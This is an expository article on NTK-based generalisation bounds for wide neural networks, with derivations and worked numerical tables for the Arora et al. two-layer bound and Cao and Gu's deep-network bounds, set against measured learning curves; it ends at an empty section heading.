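# Generalisation bounds of order 1/√N for wide neural networks, compared with measured learning curves

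## Background: test error, learning curves and wide networks

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the error a trained model makes on data it has never seen. For a long time these bounds were of little use for neural networks, because they grew with the number of weights, and modern networks have far more weights than training examples. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that a very wide network trained by gradient descent behaves like kernel regression, a much simpler method. Theorists soon used this result to prove bounds that do not depend on the number of weights. Most of these bounds shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples. Measured test error is often far below the bound and falls at a different rate as N grows.

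### Test error and the learning curve

A training set consists of N examples drawn independently from the same distribution. Each example is an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, with a label y. A loss function measures how badly a prediction f(x) matches its label y. Training error is the average loss over the N training examples. Test error is the average loss over the whole distribution, which researchers estimate using examples kept out of training.

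The choice of loss matters when comparing theorems with measurements. For a task with labels +1 and −1, the 0–1 error is 1 when the output has the wrong sign and 0 otherwise, so its average is the fraction of mistakes. Squared error is (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the output and y is the label. Many bounds require a Lipschitz loss, which changes by at most a fixed constant times the change in the output. Squared error is Lipschitz only if the outputs are bounded, because it gets steeper as the output moves away from the label. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) defines both the 0–1 error and the ramp loss. The ramp loss is Lipschitz. It is 1 when the sign is wrong, falls linearly to 0 as y·f(x) rises from 0 to a threshold γ, and stays at 0 above γ. It is never less than the 0–1 error, so an upper bound on the average ramp loss is also an upper bound on the fraction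 of mistakes. With label +1, threshold 1 and output 0.3, the 0–1 error is 0, the ramp loss is 0.7 and the squared error is 0.49. With output −2, the values are 1, 1 and 9.

The learning curve is test error as a function of the number of training examples, N. Many curves look like a power law, error ≈ c·N^(−β), at least over part of their range, and β is called the learning-curve exponent. On a log–log plot, a power law is a straight line with slope −β. Halving the error takes four times the data if β = 1/2 and twice the data if β = 1. According to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), most earlier theoretical work arrived at one of these two exponents. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) reviewed the literature and found power laws, exponentials and some curves on which more data increases the error, with no universal formula.

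Interpreting a learning curve's exponent requires knowing the loss and the horizontal axis. If a predictor's squared error falls as 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, its root-mean-square error falls as 1/√N. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) warns against confusing this kind of curve with error plotted against training steps. It also gives a simple case in which the data alone determine the curve's shape. Suppose a learner masters each situation the first time it meets it. If K situations are equally common, the fraction still unmastered after N examples is about e^(−N/K), so the curve is exponential. If the frequencies instead follow a power law, with a few common situations and a long tail of rare ones, the learning curve is also a power law.

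### Where 1/√N comes from

The simplest bound concerns one predictor f that somebody fixed before seeing any data. Take a loss between 0 and 1, and write Z₁, …, Z_N for the losses on the N examples. They are independent, and their common mean is the test error R. Their average is the training error R̂. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−sNε) · E[e^(s·Σ(R − Zᵢ))].

Independence splits the expectation into N factors, and each factor is at most e^(s²/8), because a variable that stays inside an interval of length 1 can only spread so far (Hoeffding's lemma). The right-hand side is then at most e^(−sNε + Ns²/8). The best choice is s = 4ε, which leaves e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε yields Hoeffding's inequality in the form learning theorists use: with probability at least 1 − δ,

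R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

At 95 per cent confidence δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so at N = 10,000 the margin is √(3.0/20,000) = 0.012. Zhu (2019), in *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, lists the margins for smaller samples: 0.39 at N = 10, 0.12 at 100 and 0.04 at 1,000. A hundred times more data makes the margin ten times smaller, because the typical error of a mean of N independent numbers shrinks as 1/√N.

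The 95 per cent refers to the random draw of the training set. Some training sets are unrepresentative, and for those the inequality can fail. If a hundred laboratories each collected their own 10,000 examples, the inequality would hold for about 95 or more of the samples, but no laboratory could tell from its own sample whether it held there. The bound is also only an upper limit, so the true error can be anywhere below it.

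A bound is vacuous when it is no better than the largest possible error, such as a limit of 1.3 on the fraction of mistakes. A limit of 0.6 on a balanced two-class task is not strictly vacuous, but it is worse than the expected error of 0.5 from random guessing. Nagarajan argues that a bound can be numerically far too large and still explain something if it changes as the real error does, and that missing the dependence on N is a more basic flaw than missing small effects of other settings. Both the size of a bound and its dependence on N therefore matter.

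### Why a trained network needs a complexity factor

The derivation fails at its first step for a trained network. Gradient descent uses all N examples to choose the network, so the losses on those examples are no longer independent draws whose mean is the test error. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a well-known experiment that Nagarajan recounts. They gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and trained an ordinary network on it. The network reached zero training error, but its test error was 90 per cent, the same as random guessing. Hoeffding's inequality, wrongly applied to that network, would have bounded its test error below 1 per cent.

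The usual repair is uniform convergence: prove that training and test error are close for every function the training could have picked, all at once. Each function has its own small collection of misleading training sets, and the proof has to add these collections up. For a finite class of G functions the margin becomes

√((ln G + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

Zhu illustrates the effect of searching with US presidential elections, using 56 elections and about 3,100 counties. Suppose someone searches the counties and finds one that has always voted for the winner. The margin at 95 per cent confidence is 0.31 for a county found this way, compared with 0.16 for a county named in advance.

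The factor ln G accounts for the search over G candidates, and for networks it is very large. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, counts every network that fits in 100 megabytes of memory. The argument then needs about 28 billion examples to show, with only 50 per cent confidence, that the network that does best on the training data has a test error within 20 percentage points of the lowest possible in that class. Bounds based on the number of weights p are also too weak for large networks, because they scale as √(p/N) and become vacuous once p reaches N.

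Rademacher complexity is a finer measure than a simple count. It is how well a class of functions can match random plus and minus signs on the training inputs, averaged over the signs. A single function scores 0 on average, and a class that can reproduce every pattern of signs with outputs of ±1 scores 1, which makes the resulting bound vacuous. But the random-label experiment limits any measure that depends only on the architecture. The same network fitted both the true and the random labels, so such a measure has the same value in both runs, and that value must be large enough for the bound to hold on the random labels. A useful measure must depend on the function that training found. Theorists can write that function down for very wide networks.

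### Wide networks as linear models

Let θ₀ be the network's weights at the random start and θ its weights later on. Close to the start, the output is approximately

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where f₀ is the untrained network and ∇f₀(x) is the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight. This model is linear in the weights, though still a complicated function of x. For a narrow network it fails quickly as the weights move. For a wide one it holds throughout training, because the weights hardly need to move.

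A wide network can fit its labels with such small changes to each neuron that its linear approximation around the initial weights stays accurate. In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, the output sums the neurons' responses with a prefactor of 1/√m. At m = 10,000 the prefactor is 0.01, so if every neuron's response shifts by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which is enough to fit a label. The error of the linear approximation depends on the square of each shift. For an activation with curvature around 1, the error is about 0.01²/2 = 0.00005 per neuron, which adds up to 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.00005 = 0.005 in the output. With 100 neurons, each would have to shift by 0.1 and the output error would be about 0.05. In general the error falls as 1/√m.

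In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues proved this for networks with any number of layers: if the learning rate is below a certain threshold, the trained network stays within a distance of order 1/√m of its linear version. They also trained networks with three hidden layers and various widths on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the input and output weights shrank as 1/√m, and that of the weights in between as 1/m. Theorems for deep networks differ a great deal on how much width is enough for a given N.

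Once the model is linear, training depends on the data only through one function of pairs of inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

K(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x)·∇f₀(x′).

The tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on x moves the prediction at x′. For example, the two-weight model f(x) = w·x has gradient x with respect to w, so K(x, x′) = x·x′. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the kernel value is 0.6, and each input's value with itself is 1, so a training step on one input that raises its output by 0.1 raises the output at the other by 0.06.

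In a network of finite width, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes as they are trained. Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width, the kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the scale of the starting weights, and that it stays constant during training. Training with a nearly constant kernel is called the kernel regime. Their proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another and assumes a smooth activation, but their experiments used the ReLU, which is not smooth at zero. Over ten random starts at each width, the kernel had visibly inflated after 200 training steps at width 500 but had barely changed at width 10,000.

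### Kernel regression, modes and the RKHS norm

With a fixed kernel and squared error, the outcome of training has a closed form. Let K now also stand for the N by N matrix of kernel values between training inputs, y for the vector of labels and u for the vector of outputs on the training set. Gradient descent with a small learning rate η follows du/dt = −ηK(u − y), so the errors decay exponentially and u ends at y. The network fits the training set exactly. At a new input x, averaged over random starts, its prediction is

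f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y,

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is kernel regression without regularisation.

If both training inputs above have the label +1, the formula predicts 1.1 at the new input (0.8, 0.6). If their labels are +1 and −1, it predicts −0.4. The complexity term Q = yᵀK⁻¹y is 1.25 for equal labels and 5 for opposite ones. In this small model, Q is the squared length of the weight vector that fits the labels, which is (1, 0.5) for equal labels and (1, −2) for opposite ones. Fitting different labels to similar inputs takes a longer weight vector. *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, gives the kernel bound as √(Q/N) up to a constant, so the complexity factor in this bound depends on the labels.

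Q can be explained through the kernel's modes, which are its eigenfunctions φᵢ. Multiplying the kernel by φᵢ and averaging over the inputs gives λᵢφᵢ, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue. Any target the kernel can represent is a weighted sum of modes, and gradient descent shrinks the error in mode i by a factor of e^(−λᵢt) after training time t. On 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error in the top mode, which is almost a constant function, therefore halves in about 15 units of training time, while the error in the next mode takes about 640.

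The same ordering determines how much data each mode needs. Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2020), in *Learning curves for deep neural networks*, used inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 50 dimensions, where the modes of a fully connected network are polynomials. For a four-layer ReLU network, with the kernel cut off after its cubic terms, the eigenvalues were 3.19 for constants, 7.27 × 10⁻³ for linear functions, 5.98 × 10⁻⁶ for quadratics and 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ for cubics. To a first approximation, the network learns a share λ/(λ + σ²/N) of a mode from N examples, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Even with noiseless labels, the discarded part of the kernel acts like noise, with σ² = 0.018 in this example. At N = 1,000 the network has learned over 99 per cent of a linear target, about 25 per cent of a quadratic one and less than 1 per cent of a cubic one. The steepness of the learning curve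 thus depends on which modes make up the target. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) summarises this with a cumulative power distribution, the share of the target that falls within the top modes. The error drops faster when that share is larger.

The RKHS norm measures the size of a function using the same eigenvalues. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions a kernel can build.) If f has the component fᵢ in mode i, its squared norm is Σ fᵢ²/λᵢ. On the 50-dimensional sphere, a function with mean square 1 has a squared norm of about 138 if it is linear, about 167,000 if it is quadratic and about 6 million if it is cubic. Q is the squared norm of the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the training labels, so when the labels contain no noise, Q is at most the squared norm of the target.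 The bound and the learning curve therefore depend on the same eigenvalues through different formulas.

In discussing earlier work, Cohen and colleagues wrote that the recent bounds for this regime decay as 1/√N at best, while their own predicted curves typically lie well below that. They supported this with a log–log plot of measured curves beside a 1/√N line, which shows that the slopes differ but does not give the value of any bound at any N. How large is the gap between the bounds and the measured curves, and what causes it?

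## Computing the guarantee for a two-layer network

To measure how far a bound lies above a learning curve, we need the bound's value at a given N, but many bounds depend on properties of the trained network and can't be computed until training has finished. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound whose main part depends only on the training inputs and labels. The main part is √(2Q/N), where Q is the complexity term yᵀH⁻¹y and H is the kernel matrix of a network with one hidden layer.

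### The network and its kernel

The network has m hidden neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x).

Here σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Neuron r has a weight vector wᵣ, which starts as a random Gaussian vector with standard deviation κ in each coordinate, and an output weight aᵣ, which is +1 or −1 at random. Gradient descent on the squared error updates the wᵣ but not the aᵣ. Every input has length 1, and every label lies between −1 and 1.

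The derivative of f with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if the neuron is active on x, meaning that wᵣ·x is not negative, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying these derivatives for two inputs x and x′ and adding over the neurons gives x·x′ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both. In a very wide network this fraction is close to a probability. A random direction lies on the positive side of both inputs with probability (π − θ)/2π, where θ is the angle between them. The entries of H are therefore

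Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π.

The entry of H is 1/2 for an input paired with itself, 1/6 for two inputs at 60 degrees, and 0 for two at right angles. Q is the dot product of y and z, where z solves Hz = y. With 10,000 examples, H has 100 million entries, which fit in a laptop's memory. Solving the equation needs about 3 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, which takes a computer seconds to minutes.

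### The theorem and its conditions

Choose a failure probability δ, such as 0.05. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample and the random starting weights, the test loss of the trained network is at most

√(2Q/N) + O(√(log(N/(λ₀δ)) / N)),

where λ₀ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of H. The text below calls √(2Q/N) the leading term.

The loss must lie between 0 and 1, equal 0 when the output equals the label, and be Lipschitz with constant 1. Absolute error capped at 1 meets these conditions. For labels of +1 and −1, so does the ramp loss with threshold 1, which equals 1 on every mistake, so the same expression also bounds the fraction of mistakes.

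The smallest eigenvalue of H must be at least λ₀ with probability 1 − δ/3. This eigenvalue is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel, which is true of most real datasets after duplicates are removed. Training must run for at least about log(N/δ)/(ηλ₀) steps, where η is the learning rate.

The width m does not appear in the bound, but the theorem holds only for enormous widths. The starting scale κ must be of order λ₀δ/N or smaller, and the proof of zero training error then requires m to grow at least as fast as N⁸. At N = 10,000 that is 10³² neurons, ignoring constants. Later theorems, including those for deep networks, require less width or more, depending on the method of proof.

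### The proof, and where 1/√N enters

The first task is to find how far training moves the weights. Let zᵢ be the list of derivatives of the output at training input xᵢ, and let Z be the matrix with the zᵢ as columns, so that ZᵀZ = H. Because κ is small, the network's outputs start near 0. If the derivatives stay constant, the errors on the training set after k steps are −(I − ηH)ᵏy, and step k changes the weights by ηZ(I − ηH)ᵏy. These changes form a geometric series with the sum ZH⁻¹y, and its squared length is

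yᵀH⁻¹ZᵀZH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y = Q.

The weights therefore move a distance of √Q in the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

In a real network the derivatives change, because a neuron can switch between active and inactive on an input x. It can switch only if its starting value wᵣ·x is closer to 0 than the distance the neuron moves. That distance shrinks as 1/√m, so few neurons switch in a wide network. A small κ brings the starting values closer to 0 and makes switching more common. The theorem requires a small κ to keep the starting outputs small, so it also requires a very large m to keep switching rare.

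The second task is to measure how flexible the networks within that distance are. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions F on the training inputs is

Rad(F) = (1/N) · E[max over f in F of Σ εᵢ f(xᵢ)],

where the εᵢ are independent random signs and E is the average over them. Let F contain the linearised networks whose weights lie within distance B of the start. The starting outputs are the same for every function in F, so they average to 0. What remains is the dot product of the weight change with the vector Σ εᵢzᵢ. It is largest when the weight change points along that vector, and its value is then B times the vector's length. Each zᵢ has squared length 1/2 and the cross terms average to 0, so the mean squared length of the sum is N/2 and its mean length is at most √(N/2). Dividing by N gives

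Rad(F) ≤ (B/N) · √(N/2) = B/√(2N).

The bound shrinks as 1/√N because vectors with random signs partly cancel, so a sum of N of them grows only as √N and their average shrinks as 1/√N. The same cancellation produces the 1/√N in Hoeffding's inequality. It happens with any kernel, and *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the general form, (B/N)·√(Σ K(xᵢ, xᵢ)), from earlier work. The labels affect this expression only through B.

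This estimate is nearly exact for small cases. With two inputs at 60 degrees, the length of Σ εᵢzᵢ is 1.155 when the signs agree and 0.816 when they differ. The mean length is 0.986, and the estimate is 1.

The last task is to turn flexibility into a bound on test loss. The standard theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

test loss − training loss ≤ 2·Rad(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

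The factor of 2 comes from comparing the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Swapping example i between the two samples changes nothing on average, so the proof can attach a random sign to each difference. The signed sum then splits into one part for each sample, and each part contributes one Rademacher complexity. With B = √Q, the leading term 2B/√(2N) equals √(2Q/N).

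The standard theorem needs a class chosen before anyone sees the data, but √Q depends on the labels. The proof therefore applies the theorem to one class for each distance B = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to about √(N/λ₀), which √Q cannot exceed. Dividing the failure probability among these classes adds the logarithm to the theorem's second term. Rounding √Q up to a whole number, allowing for finite width and leaving a little training error add another 5/√N in the published proof.

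Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, argue that bounds based on the Frobenius distance are often vacuous in practice. They replace this distance with a path norm, which multiplies the distance each neuron moved by the size of its output weight and sums the results. With output weights of size 1/√m, the path norm is never larger than the Frobenius distance, and the two are equal if all neurons move equally far. If only 100 of 10,000 neurons move, all by the same distance, the path norm is ten times smaller than the Frobenius distance.

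Their bound covers networks of any width and does not assume the kernel regime. They report values below 1 for heavily overparameterised networks. But the constant is larger, at least 4.2 instead of the 0.71 in B/√(2N), and the bound also includes a factor that grows with the logarithm of the width and a term for the starting weights. For very wide networks in the kernel regime, where the movement is spread over many neurons, the older estimate is usually smaller.

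### Small cases by hand

For two inputs at 60 degrees, H has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2/3 for the direction (1, 1) and 1/3 for (1, −1). Equal labels give Q = 2/(2/3) = 3, and opposite labels give Q = 2/(1/3) = 6. The leading terms are √3 ≈ 1.7 and √6 ≈ 2.4, both vacuous, as expected with two examples. The opposite labels also take about twice as long to fit, because their eigenvalue is half as large.

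When the two inputs are only 1 degree apart, Q is 2.0 if their labels are equal and about 700 if they are opposite. Near-duplicates with conflicting labels can therefore dominate Q in a real dataset.

If all N inputs are at right angles to one another, H is half the identity matrix. Then Q = 2N for any labels of +1 and −1, and the leading term is √(2 · 2N/N) = 2 at every N. It does not shrink because the kernel finds no similarity between the inputs, and so nothing learned from one example carries over to another. (This can happen only while N is no larger than the number of input dimensions.)

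With random labels, the leading term is also at least 2 on average, whatever the inputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Q ≥ N²/(yᵀHy) for labels of +1 and −1. The average of yᵀHy over random labels is the sum of the diagonal of H, which is N/2. Since 1/√t is a convex function of t, the average of √Q is at least N/√(N/2) = √(2N), so the average leading term is at least 2. A bound below 1/2 would be wrong here, because no method can predict random labels better than guessing.

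### Experiments with true and random labels

Arora and colleagues tested whether the leading term can distinguish real labels from random ones. They took 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images from the first two classes of each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (photographs). They scaled every image to length 1 and labelled the two classes +1 and −1. The network had 10,000 hidden neurons, a starting scale κ of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. They trained it on all the training images at once until the training loss converged. They replaced a chosen portion of the training and test labels with random signs and compared the leading term with the test error.

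On both datasets the leading term rose with the portion of random labels and closely followed the trend of the test error. The eigenvectors of H help to explain this, because Q is the sum of (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ, where vᵢ is an eigenvector of H and λᵢ its eigenvalue. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which add little to Q, while the random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. As the theory predicts, gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones. It was extremely slow on a third set of labels, built from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

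The guarantee can match a trend more easily than a value. If a fraction p of the labels is random, the average of Q is (1 − p)² times its value for the true labels plus p(2 − p) times the trace of H⁻¹. The trace is at least 2N, so the root mean square of the leading term is at least 2√(p(2 − p)) for any N.

| Portion of random labels | Least value of the leading term | Mistakes of a classifier that knows the true classes |
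|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 5% |
| 20% | 1.20 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.73 | 25% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 50% |

Both columns rise together, but the bound on the fraction of mistakes becomes vacuous once about 13 per cent of the labels are random.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different bound, which tracks the loss gradients throughout training and does not assume a fixed kernel. They trained a two-layer network with 400 hidden neurons on 4,000 CIFAR photographs of cats and dogs. The main term of their bound and the measured gap between test and training loss both rose with the fraction of random labels. For kernel regression, their main term reduces to the same form as the leading term here, with Q under the square root.

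Both experiments changed the labels and kept N fixed. They are evidence that Q separates easy labels from hard ones at one sample size, but they do not test whether the bound falls with N at the same rate as the error. Their networks were also far narrower than the theorem requires, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

Su and Yang (2019) pointed out in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that the formula alone does not determine how the bound depends on N, because Q is recalculated for each training set and can grow. If the labels follow the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue λ, the leading term is √(2/λ). This is at least 2 at any N, since λ cannot exceed the average eigenvalue of 1/2. The bound falls as fast as 1/√N only if Q stays bounded as the training set grows, which may not be true for real labels.

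### Targets for which the bound falls as 1/√N

For some target functions Q does stay bounded. Arora and colleagues considered labels y = α(β·x)ᵖ, where β is a fixed vector, α is a number and the power p is 1 or an even number. They proved that

√Q ≤ 3p·|α|·‖β‖ᵖ

at every N, where ‖β‖ is the length of β. For a linear target, y = β·x with ‖β‖ = 1, this gives Q ≤ 9 and a leading term of at most √(18/N). That is 1 at N = 18 and 0.1 at N = 1,800.

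Whether 0.1 is a good guarantee depends on the size of the labels. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in 50 dimensions, a typical label is small, and always predicting 0 gives an average absolute error of 0.113. The leading term falls below 0.113 only when N exceeds about 1,400. Ordinary least squares would recover β exactly from 50 noiseless examples.

The constant 9 is larger than it needs to be, because the proof in the paper's appendix gives Q ≤ 4 for this target. To see why, let K be the matrix of dot products xᵢ·xⱼ. The formula for H expands into a power series,

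H = K/4 + (1/2π)(K² + K⁴/6 + 3K⁶/40 + …),

with each power taken entry by entry. Every term is a valid kernel matrix, so H is at least as large as K/4 alone. The kernel K fits a linear target with a squared norm of 1, and a kernel four times smaller needs a squared norm four times larger. With Q ≤ 4 the leading term is √(8/N), which drops below 0.113 at about N = 620.

The terms usually included in the O(·) are larger than the leading term here. The table adds them up for the linear target, using Q ≤ 9 and the constants of the published proof, with δ = 0.05 and λ₀ = 0.05. The third column is the 5/√N from rounding, finite width and training error. The fourth is the last term of the standard theorem, with the failure probability divided among the classes.

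| N | Leading term | 5/√N | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.053 |

The total guarantees an improvement over always outputting 0 only from about N = 21,000, which is 15 times as many examples as the leading term alone would require. A more careful proof for an infinitely wide, fully trained network would cut the 5 to about 1.4, but it would leave the confidence term, which is the largest of the three. A plot of √(2Q/N) next to a measured curve therefore shows a value smaller than the proved guarantee.

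The power series also bounds Q for other targets. If the coefficient of Kᵖ in the series is b, the target (β·x)ᵖ with ‖β‖ = 1 has Q ≤ 1/b. For p = 2 this bound is 2π, or about 6.3, and the leading term falls to 0.1 at about N = 1,260. For p = 4 the bound is 12π, or about 38, and the leading term falls to 0.1 at about N = 7,500. The published formula, which covers all even powers, gives N = 7,200 for p = 2 and N = 28,800 for p = 4.

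Sums of such targets are also learnable, because √Q behaves like a length: its value for a sum is at most the sum of the separate values. This extends the guarantee to a wide class of functions:

- Quadratic functions xᵀAx have √Q of at most 6 times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of A.
- The function cos(β·x) − 1 has √Q of at most 3‖β‖·sinh(‖β‖).
- The function z·arctan(z/2) with z = β·x and ‖β‖ ≤ 1 also has a bounded Q. An earlier theorem for two-layer networks did not cover it, because that theorem demanded a smoother target.

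These guarantees weaken quickly as the target varies faster. Consider the target (cos(β·x) − 1)/2, whose labels stay between −1 and 0. The leading term falls to 0.1 at about N = 620 when ‖β‖ = 1, but takes about 62 million examples to do so when ‖β‖ = 5.

The list omits odd powers above 1 because the odd part of the network's output, the part that changes sign when x does, is always linear. This follows from σ(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, which shows that a ReLU without a bias is half a linear function plus half an absolute value. The network therefore cannot learn (β·x)³ with any choice of weights or any amount of data.

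*Learning the gravitational force law and other analytic functions* (Agarwala, Das and colleagues, 2020) removed the restriction by adding a constant coordinate to every input. The power series of the new kernel contains every power, and the coefficient of the p-th power shrinks slowly, in proportion to p^(−3/2). This extends the guarantee to all analytic functions (those that equal a convergent power series) and to their products and compositions. For example, a wide ReLU network can learn the gravitational force between k bodies that keep a minimum distance from one another, with error ε, from k^(O(ln(k²/ε))) examples.

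Agarwala and colleagues use the same method to compare kernels. For the target (β·x)ᵖ, the bound on √Q grows as √(p!) for the Gaussian kernel and as p for the modified ReLU kernel. At p = 10, these factors are about 1,900 and 10. In their experiments on simulated gravitational forces, wide ReLU networks reached a lower test error than Gaussian kernels. The bounds therefore gave the correct ranking of the two methods, although they describe bounds of this kind as not tight.

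## Guarantees for deep networks and the width they need

The two-layer theorem covers only networks with a single hidden layer. Deep networks are harder to analyse, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to every layer above it. Bounds for deep networks mostly shrink as 1/√N too, but they differ from one another in their assumptions about the data and in the width they require, which ranges from a power of log N to N⁷ neurons per layer.

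### Comparison with a smaller network

The two-layer theorem measures how hard the task is by the complexity term Q. In *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) instead used OPT, the lowest test loss that any two-layer network of some fixed small size with smooth activations reaches. They proved that a much wider ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one randomly chosen example at a time, reaches a test loss of at most OPT + ε, averaged over the training steps. OPT can be well above 0, so the theorem allows noisy labels. It also assumes almost nothing about the inputs except that they have length 1.

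The number of examples needed is of order C²k³p²/ε², where p is the number of neurons in the small network, k is the number of outputs and C measures the complexity of its activation function. The excess over OPT therefore falls as 1/√N. The number of examples depends on the width of the trained network only through logarithms. The constants are very large, though. C contains an unspecified constant, for which the paper gives 10,000 as an example. A linear target then has C = 10,000, and because the theorem covers only ε below 1/(pkC), the guarantee applies only below ε = 0.0001, which requires at least about 10¹⁶ examples.

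Allen-Zhu and colleagues also proved a version for three-layer networks that goes beyond the kernel regime. Their proof replaces the linear approximation with a quadratic one, so that changes in the two hidden layers can interact. It requires a modified training method with weight decay, an extra penalty on the weights and added random noise. Neither version covers small networks with ReLU activations, because the complexity of a smooth function that approximates a ReLU to accuracy ε grows exponentially in 1/ε.

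### A first bound for any depth

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, bounded the test error of networks of any depth. Their theorem requires about 1/ε⁴ examples to reach an error of ε, so the bound falls only as N^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much data.

The slow rate comes from the distance the weights travel. If every layer has moved by at most τ, the main term in the gap between training and test error is of order τ√(m/N), where m is the width. Gradient descent needs to move each layer by about 1/(ε√m) to bring a smoothed version of the training error down to ε. The width cancels, and the bound becomes

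ε + 1/(ε√N),

ignoring depth, logarithms and constants. Training longer reduces the first term and increases the second. The best compromise is ε = N^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at N = 10,000.

The error of the linear approximation adds a term of order ε^(−4/3)·m^(−1/6). Keeping this term below ε requires a width m of ε^(−14), or 10¹⁴ neurons per layer for ε = 0.1.

The theorem also assumes that some infinitely wide network with random hidden weights and bounded output weights gets every label right by at least a minimum amount, called the margin. If the only assumption is that the inputs are some distance apart, the bound is vacuous and does not fall with N. Cao and Gu note that this is unavoidable, since inputs can be far apart and still have random labels.

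### Summing the losses of one training pass

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the requirement to about 1/ε² examples, which restores the 1/√N rate. Their measure of difficulty is a class of linearised networks,

f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·V,

where f₀ is the untrained network and V is a weight change of at most R/√m in each layer. Their starting weights are smaller by a factor of about √m than those of the two-layer theorem, so R corresponds to the distance √Q there.

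The theorem bounds the expected fraction of mistakes on new data by

min over the class of (4/N) Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + O(LR/√N + √(ln(1/δ)/N)),

where L is the number of layers and δ is the failure probability. The first term is four times the lowest training loss in the class. The loss is the logistic loss, which is 0.69 when the output is 0 and 0.05 when the output is 3 on the correct side.

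A larger R lowers the first term and raises the second. If the class with R = 1 contains a function that adds at least 0.1 on the correct side for every training example, then radius R gives a margin of 0.1R and a loss of about e^(−0.1R). Assuming the unspecified constant is 1 and the starting outputs are negligible, the best radius for a two-layer network with N = 10,000 is about 30, and the bound is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. At N = 1,000,000 the best radius is about 53 and the bound is 0.13. A hundred times more data makes the bound only about six times smaller, rather than ten, because the best radius grows with N.

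The proof does not use Rademacher complexity. It follows SGD through a single pass over the data, with the weights W₁ before the first example, W₂ before the second, and so on. Let W* be any fixed set of weights within R/√m of the start in each layer. A wide network is almost linear in its weights near the start, so the loss on example i is almost convex. For a convex loss, the excess loss at step i is at most the dot product of the gradient with Wᵢ − W*. With step size η, this equals

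(‖Wᵢ − W*‖² − ‖Wᵢ₊₁ − W*‖² + ‖Wᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ‖²) / 2η.

Adding this up over all N steps cancels every distance except the first and the last. The first contributes at most LR²/(2ηm). The squared step lengths contribute about LηmN, because the squared gradient is of order m in each layer. After division by N, the excess loss per example is

LR²/(2ηmN) + Lηm.

The first term is large when the step size η is small, and the second is large when η is large. The proof gets its 1/√N rate by setting η = R/(m√N), which makes both terms of order LR/√N.

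The other part of the proof converts training losses into test error. The weights Wᵢ depend only on the examples before example i, so the mistake they make on example i is an unbiased estimate of their test error. The average of N such estimates lies within about √(2 ln(1/δ)/N) of the average test error of the N networks. The algorithm outputs one of these N intermediate networks, picked at random.

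The bound therefore applies to a typical network from the first pass over the training data. A learning curve usually shows the final network after many passes. The conversion argument does not cover that network because it has already been trained on every example.

### The kernel form and a test on handwritten digits

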